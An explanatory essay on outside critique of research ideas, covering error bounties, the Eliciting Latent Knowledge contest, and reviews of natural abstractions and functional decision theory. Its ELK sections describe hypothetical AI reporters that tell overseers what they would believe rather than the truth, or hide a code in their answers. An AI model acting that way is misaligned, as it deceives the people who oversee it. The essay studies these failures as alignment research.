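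Suitable reviewers are also hard to find. Hussey told Nature that they may need more technical knowledge than the authors, and they can't have a conflict of interest. Those who are suitable are often doctoral students or recently qualified researchers, who could harm their careers by casting doubt on an established scientist's work. Hussey now teaches a master's course in finding errors, partly to increase the number of suitable reviewers.

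The Red Team Challenge had more than four volunteers for each place, but it needed only five critics for one manuscript, and the authors had asked for the criticism. An ERROR reviewer examines work that already has a reputation, whose authors may have agreed to the review without much enthusiasm, and a higher fee doesn't remove the risk of criticizing such work.

To finish 100 papers in four years, ERROR needed to publish a review about every two weeks. By July 2025, it had published four, one of which had found a major error. With so few papers, the true rate of major errors could be anywhere from about 1 to 81 percent, even if the four were a random sample. Four reviews are also too few to show whether paying for error detection saves more money than it costs, which is one of the project's other goals.

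### What the bounties reward

A bounty directs critics towards whatever its organiser pays for. Arslan's *Bug Bounty Program* offers these payments, among others, for errors in his own work:

| What the critic finds | Bounty |
| --- | --- |
| A typo or a missing citation | A beer |
| Results that can't be reproduced | €10 |
| A coding error that changes a number in the paper, but no conclusion | €50 |
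| A better statistical model or test that leads to a different conclusion | €100 |
| A coding error that changes a conclusion | €200 |
| A coding error that changes the main conclusion in the abstract | €400 |

A critic who changes a conclusion by finding a better model earns half as much as one who does so by finding a coding error. Arslan notes that the payments don't only reflect how serious an error is. Still, competent people can agree much more easily that a line of code is wrong than that one model is better than another. Agreeing that a concept is confused is harder still, and the price list includes no payment for showing that.

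ERROR's first review had a similar limit. Poldrack was checking whether Wessel had correctly done what he set out to do, and said he wasn't reading to "pick apart problems with the design and the interpretation". A paper whose question makes no sense could therefore pass that check if its code had no errors.

Paid critics sometimes find problems beyond errors in code and arithmetic. The Red Team's critics found faults in how the experiment produced its effect. In the police study, the claim would have been wrong even if the calculation had been flawless, because the number didn't measure what the authors meant by "disproportionate". A bad framing can fail in the same way when people use a word such as "goal" or "shard" for something that doesn't behave as the word suggests. But the reviewer in the police study could fit a better model to the data and see the result disappear, and a purely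 conceptual argument usually can't be tested that way.

Neither project tested paid critics on a definition or a theoretical argument. Alignment researchers have tried related practices, including prizes for proposals and unpaid reviews of theories. A bounty on a concept would need to describe what counts as an error clearly enough for an arbiter to recognise one. Supporters of shard theory, for example, could offer money for a prediction that distinguishes it from the single-goal view, and the same amount for a convincing argument that no such prediction exists. Arslan's role as arbiter would be harder to fill, since the arbiter would have to understand the theory well without being committed to it.

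### Assigned dissent and real dissent

An organisation without a real opponent can appoint a devil's advocate, who argues against a plan whatever they privately think of it. Some experimental evidence supports this practice. In a 1990 meta-analysis of laboratory studies of decision-making, Charles Schwenk found that a devil's advocate's critique helped more than relying on an expert's recommendation alone.

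But an assigned devil's advocate is a poor substitute for someone who really disagrees. In 2001, Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues compared the two and found that the real dissenter was better at stimulating others to find solutions. One likely reason is that everyone knows the devil's advocate would have objected anyway. As with the critic who has to find something, the objection itself is almost no evidence, and listeners can treat it as a performance. When a colleague really disagrees, the others learn that someone who knows the problem has reached a different conclusion.

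Paid critics are somewhere between the two. Nobody told Lubiana which conclusion to argue for, and he did praise the code. A team hiring a critic for a framing can keep this advantage by choosing someone who already doubts the framing, as Coles did with his arbiter, and paying for their time whatever they conclude.

In a premortem, the people behind a plan imagine that it has failed and write down why, so they need no opponent. In Fischhoff's hindsight experiments, students who were told an outcome gave more weight to facts that pointed to it. A team told that its plan has failed may likewise give more weight to facts that point to failure, including weaknesses it had been ignoring.

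But false outcomes swayed those students too, so a premortem can probably make imaginary weaknesses convincing, and the team still has to check each one. For a new framing, the team might start by assuming that three years have passed and nobody has learned anything by using it. One important explanation would be that its terms fitted every result. The team could check this straight away by trying to name a result that the terms don't fit.

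## Counterexamples and prizes in the Eliciting Latent Knowledge contest

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) is the clearest example of concept red-teaming in AI alignment. Christiano, Cotra and Xu described one alignment problem, proposed a series of solutions, and tried to break each one by describing a situation in which it would fail. This gave them a clear way to decide when a solution had failed. Paul Christiano's Alignment Research Center (ARC), which published the report, then offered prizes for solutions that survived the objections found so far.

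### The diamond and the camera

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) means getting an AI system to report what it knows, even when people can't check the answer. In the main example, an AI system operates a vault's many devices to stop robbers from taking a diamond. One part of the system, the predictor, uses the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions to predict what the camera will show next. Most of these sequences are too complicated for people to follow, but people can judge whether the predicted video looks good. The system searches for actions whose predicted videos people would approve of.

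Some videos look good when the outcome is bad. A robber might replace the diamond with a fake, or with a screen that shows the camera a picture of it. The predictor can only get the video right by taking the screen into account. In that sense, it has information that the diamond is gone, which a person watching the video lacks.

Christiano and colleagues want to add a reporter, a second output of the same network, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" The obvious way to train it is on simple situations where people are sure of the answer, in the hope that it will also answer honestly in complicated ones. They found this plausible at first because the predictor already has a representation of what is going on, and translating that into words may be the most natural way to answer.

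But two different reporters would give the same answers in training. A direct translator reports what the predictor has inferred about the diamond. A human simulator uses only the video and the actions to predict what a person who saw them would believe. In simple situations that person is right, so both reporters get perfect scores. If a robber later swaps the diamond for a perfect fake, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is still there.

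Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* explains that perfect training data doesn't favour the honest reporter, the direct translator, over the human simulator, so which one training produces could be arbitrary. With imperfect data, training favours the human simulator. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people label 10,000 examples and get 100 of them wrong in a predictable way. The human simulator matches all 10,000 labels, and the direct translator matches only 9,900.

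### One round of the game

Christiano and colleagues describe their method as a game between a builder and a breaker. One person can play both roles. A round goes like this:

1. The builder proposes a training strategy.
2. The breaker describes a possible world in which it might fail, including how the predictor works inside and how people reason about what they see.
3. The builder describes the honest reporter that training should produce in that world.
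4. The breaker describes a bad reporter that training could produce instead.
5. The builder can argue that the breaker's world makes no sense, or that training would produce the honest reporter after all.

If the builder wins the argument, the breaker has to find another world. If the breaker wins, the builder needs another strategy.

In most of the breaker's worlds, the predictor reasons with a Bayes net, a network of variables whose probabilities depend on one another. People reason with a different, simpler net. Theirs might have a variable for the diamond's location, while the predictor's has a variable for what is at each point in space. An honest reporter has to translate between the two nets.

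The strategy of training on easy questions failed because all the labels came from people watching the video. So in the next round, the builder gets labels from a trusted person who knows more than the viewers. This person operates the vault, tries to fool the viewers, and then labels what really happened.

Suppose the camera's software has a hundred flaws that a person could find by looking. The operator thinks of flaws 7, 9 and 42 and exploits number 9. An observer thinks of flaws 12, 17 and 90, sees no sign that anyone has used them, and concludes that the camera is working. The old counterexample no longer works, because a reporter that simulates this observer now gives a wrong answer in training, while the direct translator gives the right one.

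The breaker replies with a more thorough simulator. It still reasons from the video with human concepts, but it checks for all hundred flaws and so detects that someone has exploited number 9. People devised every trick in the training data, so a reporter that makes the best possible use of human concepts can match the direct translator on all of them. After training, the AI system finds an attack that relies on a fact about transistors that no human knows. The simulator has no concept that would reveal the attack, so it answers that the diamond is safe. The breaker wins the round because the predictor has the information needed to answer correctly.

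The builder can try to fix this by having AI assistants teach the operator new science. But a solution must use only a little more computation than training the system without a reporter. The breaker points out that ordinary training may teach the system some things with less computation than any process people can follow, so the assistants might reach the limit before the operator learns what the system knows.

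After several such rounds, Christiano and colleagues concluded that better data wasn't enough. They turned to penalties on how the reporter works inside. For example, training could minimise

errors on the questions + λ × complexity of the reporter

where λ is the weight of the penalty. Both reporters make no errors in training, so the simpler one wins. That might be the direct translator, which needs only a dictionary between two sets of concepts, while the human simulator needs a whole model of human reasoning. The breaker's reply is that the simulator's complexity depends only on the human model, but the dictionary can grow with the predictor. If the predictor describes the world in terms of atoms, the entry for "person" may be very long. However complex the simulator is, there could be a predictor for which the honest reporter is more complex still.

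### Why a conceivable failure counts

These counterexamples don't show that a strategy would fail in a real AI system. Christiano and colleagues expect real networks to be much messier than a Bayes net. But a predictor could possibly reason this way, and under their rules a strategy has to work in every possible case, however unlikely.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" focuses on the worst case mainly because a method that works on AI systems about as capable as people might stop working soon afterwards, before anyone has time to develop a replacement. Experiments on current models might give no warning of this. The paper also argues that the worst case may be easier to study, since a researcher can test many strategies on paper in the time it takes to implement one, and that there is little reason to expect a strategy that fails in a world as simple as a Bayes net to work in a messy one.

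This standard is useful against false clarity because an idea's appeal doesn't matter under it. The idea that the reporter will translate what the predictor already knows is appealing, and a researcher who found it convincing might have stopped there. Critics could not have shown that it would probably fail, since the AI systems in question didn't exist. Under the worst-case rule, they only have to describe one coherent world in which it is false.

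The rules also restrict the breaker's stories, which can be persuasive even when they are wrong. A counterexample has to involve a question the model understands and a plainly wrong answer that the model knows is wrong. The breaker can leave out details only if they expect to be able to fill them in, as a mathematician does when skipping steps in a proof. If the breaker can't fill them in, Christiano and colleagues treat that as a sign that the breaker relied too much on intuition.

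The game made them more optimistic. They first thought the core difficulty was finding any training objective that favours the direct translator over the human simulator. After working through the penalties, they thought several could handle the simplest version of the problem, and they were no longer sure there was a fundamental obstacle.

### What the contest paid for

In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* listed the known counterexamples and offered outsiders $5,000 for any strategy that handled them all and so could be broken only by a new one. The top prize of $50,000 was for a strategy that ARC had not considered and that either seemed promising enough or took a new idea to break. ARC also gave four people a total of $11,000 for earlier proposals and expanded the list with counterexamples to those proposals.

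ARC mostly paid contestants to propose solutions and found most of the counterexamples itself, though it also offered money for new ones. This was almost the reverse of the Red Team Challenge, in which the organisers paid outsiders to find faults. The contest therefore tested ARC's doubt that the problem had an easy solution, as well as the contestants' ideas, because the prizes gave people a good reason to submit any easy solution ARC had missed.

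The Alignment Research Center (ARC) received 30 distinct proposals from 25 people before 14 January and awarded 8 of those people a total of $70,000, according to its post *ELK First Round Contest Winners*. By the end of the contest in February, ARC had received 197 proposals, according to its *ELK prize results*. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, a total of $274,000.

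The results post groups the proposals into families and describes how each one fails. These are the families that won prizes or honourable mentions:

| Proposal | Counterexample | Award |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reward answers that vary with the predictor's internal state | The reporter uses that state as a random seed to choose among worlds that fit the video | Honourable mention |
| Penalise reporters that would help another model predict what people believe | The reporter is a human simulator so scrambled that no other model can use it | Honourable mention |
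| Reward answers that help another AI system with a task | The reporter hides a code in its answers | Prize, if the proposal blocked simple codes |
| Penalise sudden changes in the answers when the predictor's state barely changes | A tiny change in the state can stand for a big change in the world | Prize |
| Penalise reporters that use too much of the predictor's state | It may take less of the state to work out what people will believe than what is true | Prize |
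| Compress the state, keeping only what the reporter needs to answer questions | The best way to compress it may involve simulating people | Prize |
| Edit the state to change one answer, then check that the other answers still make sense | The reporter treats the edit as a signal and invents a consistent story | Prize |
| Train a series of reporters for gradually stronger predictors | A predictor may add a completely new way of predicting, for which a human simulator is simpler | Prize |

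Sam Marks proposed penalising sudden changes in a reporter's answers. Suppose a robber repeatedly puts up a screen in front of the camera, faster each time, and on the tenth attempt it goes up between two frames. Almost the same thing happened on the ninth attempt, so the honest answers barely change, but the human simulator switches from reporting a theft to reporting that all is well. To penalise such jumps, training would have to use the change in the predictor's state to judge how much the world had changed. If the predictor stores its knowledge as sentences, inserting "not" barely changes its state but reverses the meaning, so the honest reporter's answers would jump as well.

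The family of proposals with the most prizewinners relied on a second AI system that uses the reporter's answers for some task, such as guessing the predictor's internal state. Honest answers should help with this task, so training rewards the reporter for helpful answers. But a code can be more useful than the truth. Suppose there are twenty yes-or-no questions that people can't check, and the true answer to each is "yes" with 90 percent probability. Honest answers then carry about 0.47 bits of information each, or 9.4 bits in total. A reporter that ignores the truth and uses the twenty answers as a code can transmit 20 bits, so training may favour it.

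Some contestants tried to prevent this by requiring the reporter's answers to be consistent with one another. ARC had to look harder for a counterexample and found one in facts that have little connection to anything else, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon. The reporter can make up answers about these without contradicting itself. Excluding irrelevant questions doesn't solve the problem, because if someone may have tampered with the camera, the video also leaves many relevant facts uncertain, including whether any tampering took place.

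No entry solved ELK. ARC described families of proposals that covered about 90 percent of the submissions, and it had a counterexample to each family. It had offered $50,000 for a solution but gave no prize above $20,000. Several entries contained tricks or counterexamples that were new to ARC, but most explored approaches it had already considered. These results are some evidence that ARC hadn't missed an easy solution, but much weaker evidence than 197 independent attempts would provide, because the contestants all started from the same problem description and list of counterexamples.

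### ARC as player and referee

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wrote the rules, attacked the entries and chose the winners. It awarded prizes at its own discretion and told contestants that the rules weren't fully precise. ARC later admitted to "many fuzzy judgment calls" and to slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest. It expected it had made plenty of mistakes but had no time to correct them. Unlike the Red Team Challenge, the contest had no independent arbiter, so a contestant whose idea ARC had misunderstood had no one else to appeal to.

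ARC took one precaution against favouritism. Holden Karnofsky's proposals would have earned $15,000 in the first round, but he was ineligible because he was on ARC's board. Publishing the counterexamples was a more important safeguard, because readers can check for themselves whether a bad reporter would pass a given test, whatever they think of how ARC distributed the prizes.

Some of the counterexamples are weaker than others. ARC wasn't sure that the bad reporter in the compression case could run in a reasonable amount of time. Another of ARC's own strategies checks a reporter's answers for consistency across many situations, and Christiano and colleagues call their argument against it "very far from watertight". For these strategies, "defeated" means only that ARC could imagine a way for them to fail that nobody has ruled out.

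### Does the method reject too much?

The comments on Alignment Research Center's *ARC's first technical report* include two later reviews. One reviewer, a contestant who was new to AI safety, got the most value from seeing the builder and breaker in action, and understood the alignment problem better after having to explain why a strategy might produce a dishonest reporter. The other thought ELK connected toy examples to philosophical problems well and gave people a better idea of how quickly the field makes progress. Both favorable reviews mostly report a sense of understanding. The list of specific failures is better evidence for the method, because anyone who proposes a similar idea can look up what went wrong with it.

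The contestant also had doubts about worst-case reasoning and would rather have ranked proposals by how much they reduce the chance of misalignment. A strategy that would produce an honest reporter in 90 percent of plausible worlds and one that would do so in 10 percent both fail ARC's standard, but the difference would matter a great deal to someone who had to deploy an AI system next year. Training on easy questions might even work well in practice, and Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that some optimists expect this.

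ARC replies that the research is useful even if no strategy survives, because it produces a list of strategies to try and shows experimenters which failures to look for. In practice, ARC also relaxed the rule in the contest by paying for strategies that were harder to break, even though it broke them all. The prizes therefore gave a rough ranking of strategies by how strange a world has to be before they fail, which may not match how likely they are to fail.

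The method might instead accept too many strategies. A strategy survives if nobody can think of a counterexample, so the result depends on the breaker's imagination. Christiano and colleagues don't treat survival as proof, and say that a strategy that seems to work on paper would be ready for testing in practice. But no strategy has reached that stage, so we don't know how reliable the method is.

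The breaker has to show that an answer is plainly wrong, which assumes that whether "the same diamond" is in the vault is a fact about the world. Charlie Steiner, a commenter, argued that it also depends on how people happen to model the world, and that a powerful search might find cases where this matters. Ramana Kumar raised a related concern about what it means for a question to be unambiguous. ARC conceded in a reply that it had no precise definition, but said this was fine for judging counterexamples as long as the strategies kept failing in clear cases. This seems right for the rounds played so far, but the lack of a definition would be a problem if a strategy failed only in borderline cases, because the players couldn't agree on who had won.

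### From a counterexample to a theorem

Christiano had put on record a 50 percent chance that ELK can be solved in the worst case, and a 25 percent chance of major progress that "qualitatively changes our picture" within a year. The first forecast has no deadline, and failing to find a solution doesn't show that none exists. The second depends on ARC's opinion of its own progress, much like the questions about what Alex Turner's team would conclude from its maze experiments.

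The Alignment Research Center (ARC) next published *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, on an open problem it described as central to its approach to ELK. To presume independence is to assume that two things are unrelated until someone finds a connection. If two faults each occur on one day in ten, we would expect both on one day in a hundred, and revise this if we learned that one causes the other. ARC wanted to make this kind of reasoning exact. It might help with the vault if it could reveal that the usual explanation for why the camera shows a diamond no longer applies. Scrutiny of the agenda continued in 2025, when David Matolcsi published a post on obstacles to ARC's work on estimating low probabilities. The post is listed in the forum index *Eliciting latent knowledge*.

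Other researchers turned the original counterexample into mathematics. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, define an answer y to a question about Y as honest if the AI system considers no other answer more probable:

P(Y = y | what it observes) ≥ P(Y = ŷ | what it observes), for every possible answer ŷ

Honesty is judged by the system's own probabilities, so an honest answer can be false. Two theorems then address training on feedback. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the system can learn to predict, every system that performs optimally will be dishonest, because it will give the answers the evaluator believes. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce a system that gives the answers the evaluator believes.

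One example is a model that learns from an engineer's labels to judge whether computer code is correct. Even if every label is right, the model could learn either to recognise correct code or to predict what the engineer would say. The two would give different answers only on code with errors too subtle for the engineer to notice.

This confirms that the breaker was right about the first strategy, even in a setting that is easier for the builder. Friedl and colleagues assume that the system and its developers describe the world with the same variables, while ARC's hardest cases come from systems that don't share our concepts. But the second result shows only that training may produce a dishonest system, not how often it will, and it applies only to training methods that have no preference among systems that perform equally well. A method that examined the system's internal workings and favoured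 honest systems could avoid this result, which fits ARC's advice to contestants that they would probably have to "open up the black box".

Friedl and colleagues offer no solution, so ELK remained unsolved in mid-2026. They point to experimental work that could help, including benchmarks for detecting when a model has tampered with measurements, models with hidden knowledge for testing extraction methods, and "activation oracles" (language models trained to explain another model's activations). EleutherAI's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* describes the research group's own work on the problem with real models. Such experiments can show that a method works on existing models, which is what the contestant who wanted probabilities was asking for, but they can't rule out a counterexample from ARC's breaker, who may imagine a model that nobody has built.

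## Outside reviews of natural abstractions and functional decision theory

In the ELK contest, a proposal failed as soon as someone described a world in which it would go wrong. Most theoretical work on alignment has no such rule, so an outside reviewer must first work out what would count as an error. Outsiders have tried this on two theories. The first is natural abstractions, based on alignment researcher John Wentworth's belief that very different minds will summarise the world in the same way. The second is functional decision theory, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI believe is a better account of how a rational agent should choose.

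### What survives a game of telephone

Wentworth's idea is called the natural abstraction hypothesis. An abstraction is a short summary of a system that leaves out most of its detail, and a natural one is a summary that many different minds would learn to use. His standard example is a box of gas. Each collision between molecules magnifies any uncertainty about how they are moving, so after a short time even a superintelligence can't predict the gas better than someone who knows only its total energy, the number of molecules and the volume of the box. If "tree" is natural in the same way, an AI system should have that concept, and researchers could look for it inside the system. In the best case, the same would be true of human values.

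Wentworth (2021), in *The Telephone Theorem*, compares the world to the party game in which people whisper a message down a line. Suppose the message is "yes" or "no", and each person passes on the wrong word 1 percent of the time. After 100 people, the last one is right only 57 percent of the time and has about 0.01 bits of information about the original message. But in a game where everyone always preserves the length of the message, the last person receives the correct length however long the line is. Wentworth claims that, in the long run, a chain either conserves a piece of information perfectly or loses it completely.

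In symbols, let M₀ be the original message and M₁, M₂ and so on the later versions, each depending only on the one before. Then

I(M₀; Mₙ₊₁) ≤ I(M₀; Mₙ)

where I is the mutual information, the number of bits that one variable carries about another. This number never rises and can't go below zero, so it must level off. Whatever information is left depends on some feature f of the messages that stops changing. In the limit,

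fₙ(Mₙ) = fₙ₊₁(Mₙ₊₁) and P(M₀ | Mₙ) = P(M₀ | fₙ(Mₙ))

The second equation means that someone who knows only the feature can guess the original message as well as someone who knows all of Mₙ.

A critical reader of the post found the mathematics "pretty tautological". One can always choose f to be the whole probability distribution P(M₀ | Mₙ), which makes the second equation true automatically. The first then means only that a chain can't keep losing information forever. Wentworth wanted f to be something simple, like the temperature of a gas, but the theorem doesn't show that a simple f exists.

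### The 2023 review

In March 2023, Erik Jenner, Leon Lang and Lawrence Chan reviewed the whole agenda in *Natural Abstractions*. They met Wentworth to check that they had understood him, and showed him a draft. One of them later explained that many people new to AI safety were excited about the work, and some overestimated its progress.

The reviewers separated two claims that readers tended to confuse. The first is that many minds learn similar abstractions. The second is that natural abstractions consist of redundant information, which is information recoverable from many different parts of a system. For example, the speed of a rotating gear is redundant because it can be measured from any small patch of the gear, while the exact motion of one atom is not redundant. The reviewers then divided the two claims into nine smaller ones.

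"Natural Abstractions: Key Claims, Theorems, and Critiques" gives formal proofs of two results that Wentworth had only sketched. The first is the Telephone Theorem, and the second, which still needed some technical conditions, is his generalisation of the Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem. The generalisation applies to a large system in which each part interacts with few others. If a short summary captures everything the system reveals about some unknown parameters, most of the system must follow a mathematically convenient type of distribution called an exponential family.

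The results on redundant information remained informal. Wentworth told the reviewers that one of the proof sketches was incorrect and that the theorem might be false. He had also mentioned a proof connecting the exponential-family result to abstractions, but that proof had failed, and he now thought the claim itself was 80 percent likely to be wrong. Readers of his posts could easily have missed how uncertain these results were.

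Jenner and colleagues also found gaps that better proofs of the same theorems wouldn't close:

- **Storage.** Two minds can have the same information in forms that are practically impossible to translate. An encrypted file contains all the information in the original, but that is no help to someone without the key. The theorems measure only the amount of information.
- **Choice of variables.** Suppose two particles are always on the same side of a line. The position of one then reveals something about the other, so the system contains redundant information. A physicist could equally describe the pair by its centre of mass and the distance between the particles, and in the reviewers' example the redundancy disappears.
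- **Infinite distance.** The Telephone Theorem concerns what remains in the limit. But the speed of a gear matters to someone standing a few feet away and is lost in noise long before it reaches another galaxy. Most useful concepts are like this.

No theorem showed that different minds converge on the same abstractions, that these abstractions are distinct from one another, or that they are small compared with the system. Wentworth had nevertheless called the claim about small summaries "basically proven", while noting that he hadn't yet dealt with their size. The reviewers replied that the claim was about size. They thought it was probably true of our universe, but they based this on everyday examples rather than the theorems.

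The reviewers criticized Wentworth for relying on intuition and examples even after an idea was no longer new. Vague claims are harder to refute than precise ones because a critic has to disprove every version instead of finding one counterexample. Wentworth called the natural abstraction hypothesis mainly empirical, and three times in 2021 he seemed to expect experiments soon, but there had been no major ones by 2023. He had engaged little with existing research, including studies of whether separately trained neural networks learn the same features, which had found mixed evidence. In one post, he had left some subtleties for a mathematician to clean up later, and the reviewers observed that none had done so.

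### What Wentworth conceded and what he rejected

Wentworth answered in the comments. The last column of this table shows where the work stood by the end of 2025, based mostly on Wentworth's *The Plan − 2025 Update*.

| Criticism | His reply in 2023 | By the end of 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The theorems ignore how minds store abstractions | Agreed, and said it was his main current work | Still on his list of open problems |
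| The definitions depend on the choice of variables | Rejected | Definitions still start from a division into parts |
| The theorems concern infinite limits | Agreed | New theorems allow for small errors in finite systems |
| Theorems don't support the key claims | Mostly agreed | Translation theorem for minds that already use natural abstractions |
| Too little precision | Mostly rejected | Formal paper published |
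| Too few experiments | Mostly rejected | Work on neural networks "wide open" |

He conceded that he had been "a bit overexcited" when he wrote "basically proven". He had assumed from his intuitions about physics that conserved information would be small, and now thought this was arguably false in general.

Wentworth argued that physics already determines the right choice of variables, because things mostly affect their neighbours. On this view, a variable that mixes the states of five distant places makes no sense as a description of the world. Jenner objected that a centre of mass combines the positions of many particles, yet physicists find it a reasonable description. The objection seems fair, and Wentworth didn't answer it in the exchange that followed.

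Wentworth defended his informality by arguing that formalising an idea too early can fix it in the wrong form. He thought academics put too much work into making results defensible when they could be learning more, and he wanted to find the right pieces quickly. He ran experiments when he could learn from them, including some small ones on networks that recognise handwritten digits. Jenner agreed that academics often overdo precision but thought Wentworth would find true results faster if he were more precise. Wentworth then admitted that finite systems had turned out to be harder than he expected when he wrote most of the posts.

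Wentworth also rejected the reviewers' more favourable view of interpretability research. They thought that understanding a network's inputs and circuits helps researchers work out what its activations mean. He replied that this had worked only for small, simple circuits such as edge detectors. He added that a whole network is itself a circuit, so if inputs and circuits were enough to work out what activations mean, there would be no interpretability problem left.

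### Soares tries to find the counterexample

Nate Soares published his own review twelve days after that one. He had pursued a similar idea at MIRI and wanted the project to succeed. He had also questioned Wentworth during a journey of about 36 hours. Most of their discussions took place more than a year before the review, so Wentworth heard the criticism long before his readers did.

Soares's clearest success concerned a different claim, that markets are a better model of intelligence than single agents because a market can turn down a guaranteed gain. Suppose Alice refuses a deal that costs her $1 and gives Bob $3, and Bob then refuses a deal that costs him $1 and gives Alice $3. Accepting both would have left each of them $2 better off. Soares pointed out that two capable people would accept both deals or agree on a side payment. Wentworth seemed to change his mind during the conversation,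 but only after abstract explanations had failed and Soares used the example of Alice and Bob.

Soares asked what Wentworth's natural abstractions theorem, which concerns infinitely many variables, could reveal about windows when there are only finitely many. He had constructed a case where the mutual information in ever larger finite systems didn't approach its value in the infinite one. The theorem worked at infinity but broke down for finite systems, whereas physicists often use equations with the opposite problem. Soares considered this fatal to the theorem in its current form, though he thought someone could probably repair it.

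His other objection was that the exponential-family theorem assumes a short summary exists, when a theory of abstraction should explain why one exists. Wentworth agreed in their private exchange that this was a great big gap, and thanked him.

Soares concluded that Wentworth had good intuitions but oversold his technical results. One commenter disagreed about the overselling, saying he had regularly asked Wentworth about his progress and always heard that the mathematics wasn't yet robust. Both accounts could be true, because people who talk to a researcher hear caveats that readers of the posts don't. Wentworth said that his estimate of how widely his mathematics applied was at a temporary high when he and Soares were talking.

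### Natural latents and a proof that failed

Wentworth and his collaborator David Lorell spent much of 2023 and 2024 on a new formulation. A latent is a variable that a mind uses to explain what it observes, such as the bias of a coin. A latent Λ is natural with respect to two parts of a system, X₁ and X₂, if it meets two conditions:

- **Mediation:** P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ). Once we know Λ, neither part tells us anything more about the other.
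- **Redundancy:** P(Λ | X₁, X₂) = P(Λ | X₁) = P(Λ | X₂). Either part alone tells us as much about Λ as both together.

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, consider two agents that make the same predictions but may explain them with different latents. If each agent's latent is both mediating and redundant, each agent can translate the other's latent into its own. A mediating latent has to account for everything that X₁ and X₂ share, and a redundant latent contains only information that they share, so the first determines the second. Because both latents have both properties, each determines the other. The conditions need to hold only approximately, which addresses the objection about infinite limits.

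The translation result is a real advance on the Telephone Theorem, but it doesn't show that any particular mind uses natural latents. It also assumes that two agents make exactly the same predictions, which no two real minds do. Wentworth and Lorell had hoped that agents with nearly the same predictions would have latents containing nearly the same information, but they found a counterexample, which they called "tiny mixtures". This seriously limits what the result implies.

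Wentworth and Lorell also wanted to simplify the theory. If X₁ and X₂ are two long runs of flips of the same coin, each run gives a good estimate of the coin's bias but doesn't determine it exactly. The bias is therefore a stochastic natural latent. A deterministic natural latent is one that we can read off either run with almost no uncertainty, such as the bias rounded to the nearest tenth (unless it falls close to a rounding boundary). In April 2025, they offered $500 for a proof that whenever a stochastic natural latent exists, a deterministic one exists that is almost as good.

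Four months later, they announced their own proof in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (∃ means "there exists"). They expected nearly all their later work on natural latents to build on the result. Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen had planned to compete for the bounty but studied the proof instead. *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* reports that they found a "fatal flaw" in one step after about 20 hours, then spent several days making sure the flaw was real.

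The proof transforms the latent in stages, and the error was supposed to grow only by a small multiple at each one. Wentworth and Lorell had published a separate theorem of this kind, claiming that if a latent met the redundancy conditions with an error of at most ε, they could replace it with a resampled version whose error was at most 9ε. Lorell (2025) wrote in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence* that Gillen and Harwood "showed us that we were wrong". He gave a new proof of the resampling result that measures the error differently. The main proof could not be repaired, and Harwood and Gillen kept trying to prove the conjecture themselves. Wentworth and Lorell announced a different proof on 11 August 2026. It has been public for about eight weeks, which is about how long critics took to show that the first proof failed.

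The broader criticisms have had less visible effect. In his 2025 update, Wentworth says natural latents are perhaps the only rigorous foothold on the problem so far, and that he is looking for the next one. His list of open problems includes the question of which ways of representing information are natural, which Jenner and colleagues had raised almost three years earlier. One reader objected that he was still jumping from a few examples to a general theory and would do better to study many particular concepts first.

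One of the 2023 reviewers later stood by the criticisms but doubted that the review had been very useful. People were discussing natural abstractions much less by then, which he attributed mainly to causes other than the review. Wentworth was writing less about the topic and no longer mentored in a training programme for new researchers, and newer fields had attracted attention. *Natural abstractions*, an entry in an online survey of alignment research, estimates that between one and ten people work on the agenda full-time.

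### Functional decision theory

Functional decision theory (FDT) treats a decision as the output of a mathematical function that other things, such as an accurate prediction of the agent, may also depend on. Under FDT, an agent should choose the output that would have the best results, taking into account everything that depends on the function.

Yudkowsky and Soares set out functional decision theory (FDT) in a 2017 paper, and its best-known application is Newcomb's problem. A predictor who is right 99 percent of the time offers you two boxes. One visibly contains $1,000. The other contains $1 million if she predicted that you would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. Under causal decision theory, the main rival, an agent considers only what the choice can still cause. The second box is already full or empty, so the agent takes both and averages $11,000. An FDT agent takes only the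 second box, because the prediction depends on the same function as the choice, and averages $990,000.

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed the paper for a philosophy journal and published his assessment on his blog in December 2018. He had recommended major revisions, but the paper had already been through one round and the editors rejected it. He thought it made a significant point but fell short in clarity, use of existing literature and argument.

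He also thought the theory was wrong. In one of his examples, a man is deciding whether to have children, which he knows would make him miserable. He believes his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT advised against having children, he would probably never have been born, and he would rather be miserable than not exist. FDT therefore tells him to have children, although he already exists and his choice cannot change that. A man who follows causal decision theory stays childless and has a better life. A defender can reply that the comparison is unfair because both men owe their existence to a father who followed FDT. If each father had followed the same theory as his son, the second man would probably never have been born.

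William MacAskill, a philosopher at Oxford, published a critique of FDT on the forum LessWrong in September 2019. In his main example, you must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will burn you to death, and Right is empty but costs $100 to take. A predictor, long dead, put the bomb in Left because she predicted that you would take Right, and she left a note telling you so. She makes a mistake only once in a trillion trillion cases. FDT recommends taking Left. MacAskill considers this absurd, because you can see the bomb and know what will happen.

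Defenders reply that we should judge the choice as a policy adopted before the prediction. Someone disposed to take Left pays nothing and almost never finds a bomb there, while someone disposed to take Right almost always pays $100. With an error rate of 1 in 10²⁴, taking Left is the better policy unless burning to death is worse than losing $10²⁶. MacAskill would say that it may be good to be the kind of person who takes Left, but the person in front of the bomb still has to decide what to do now.

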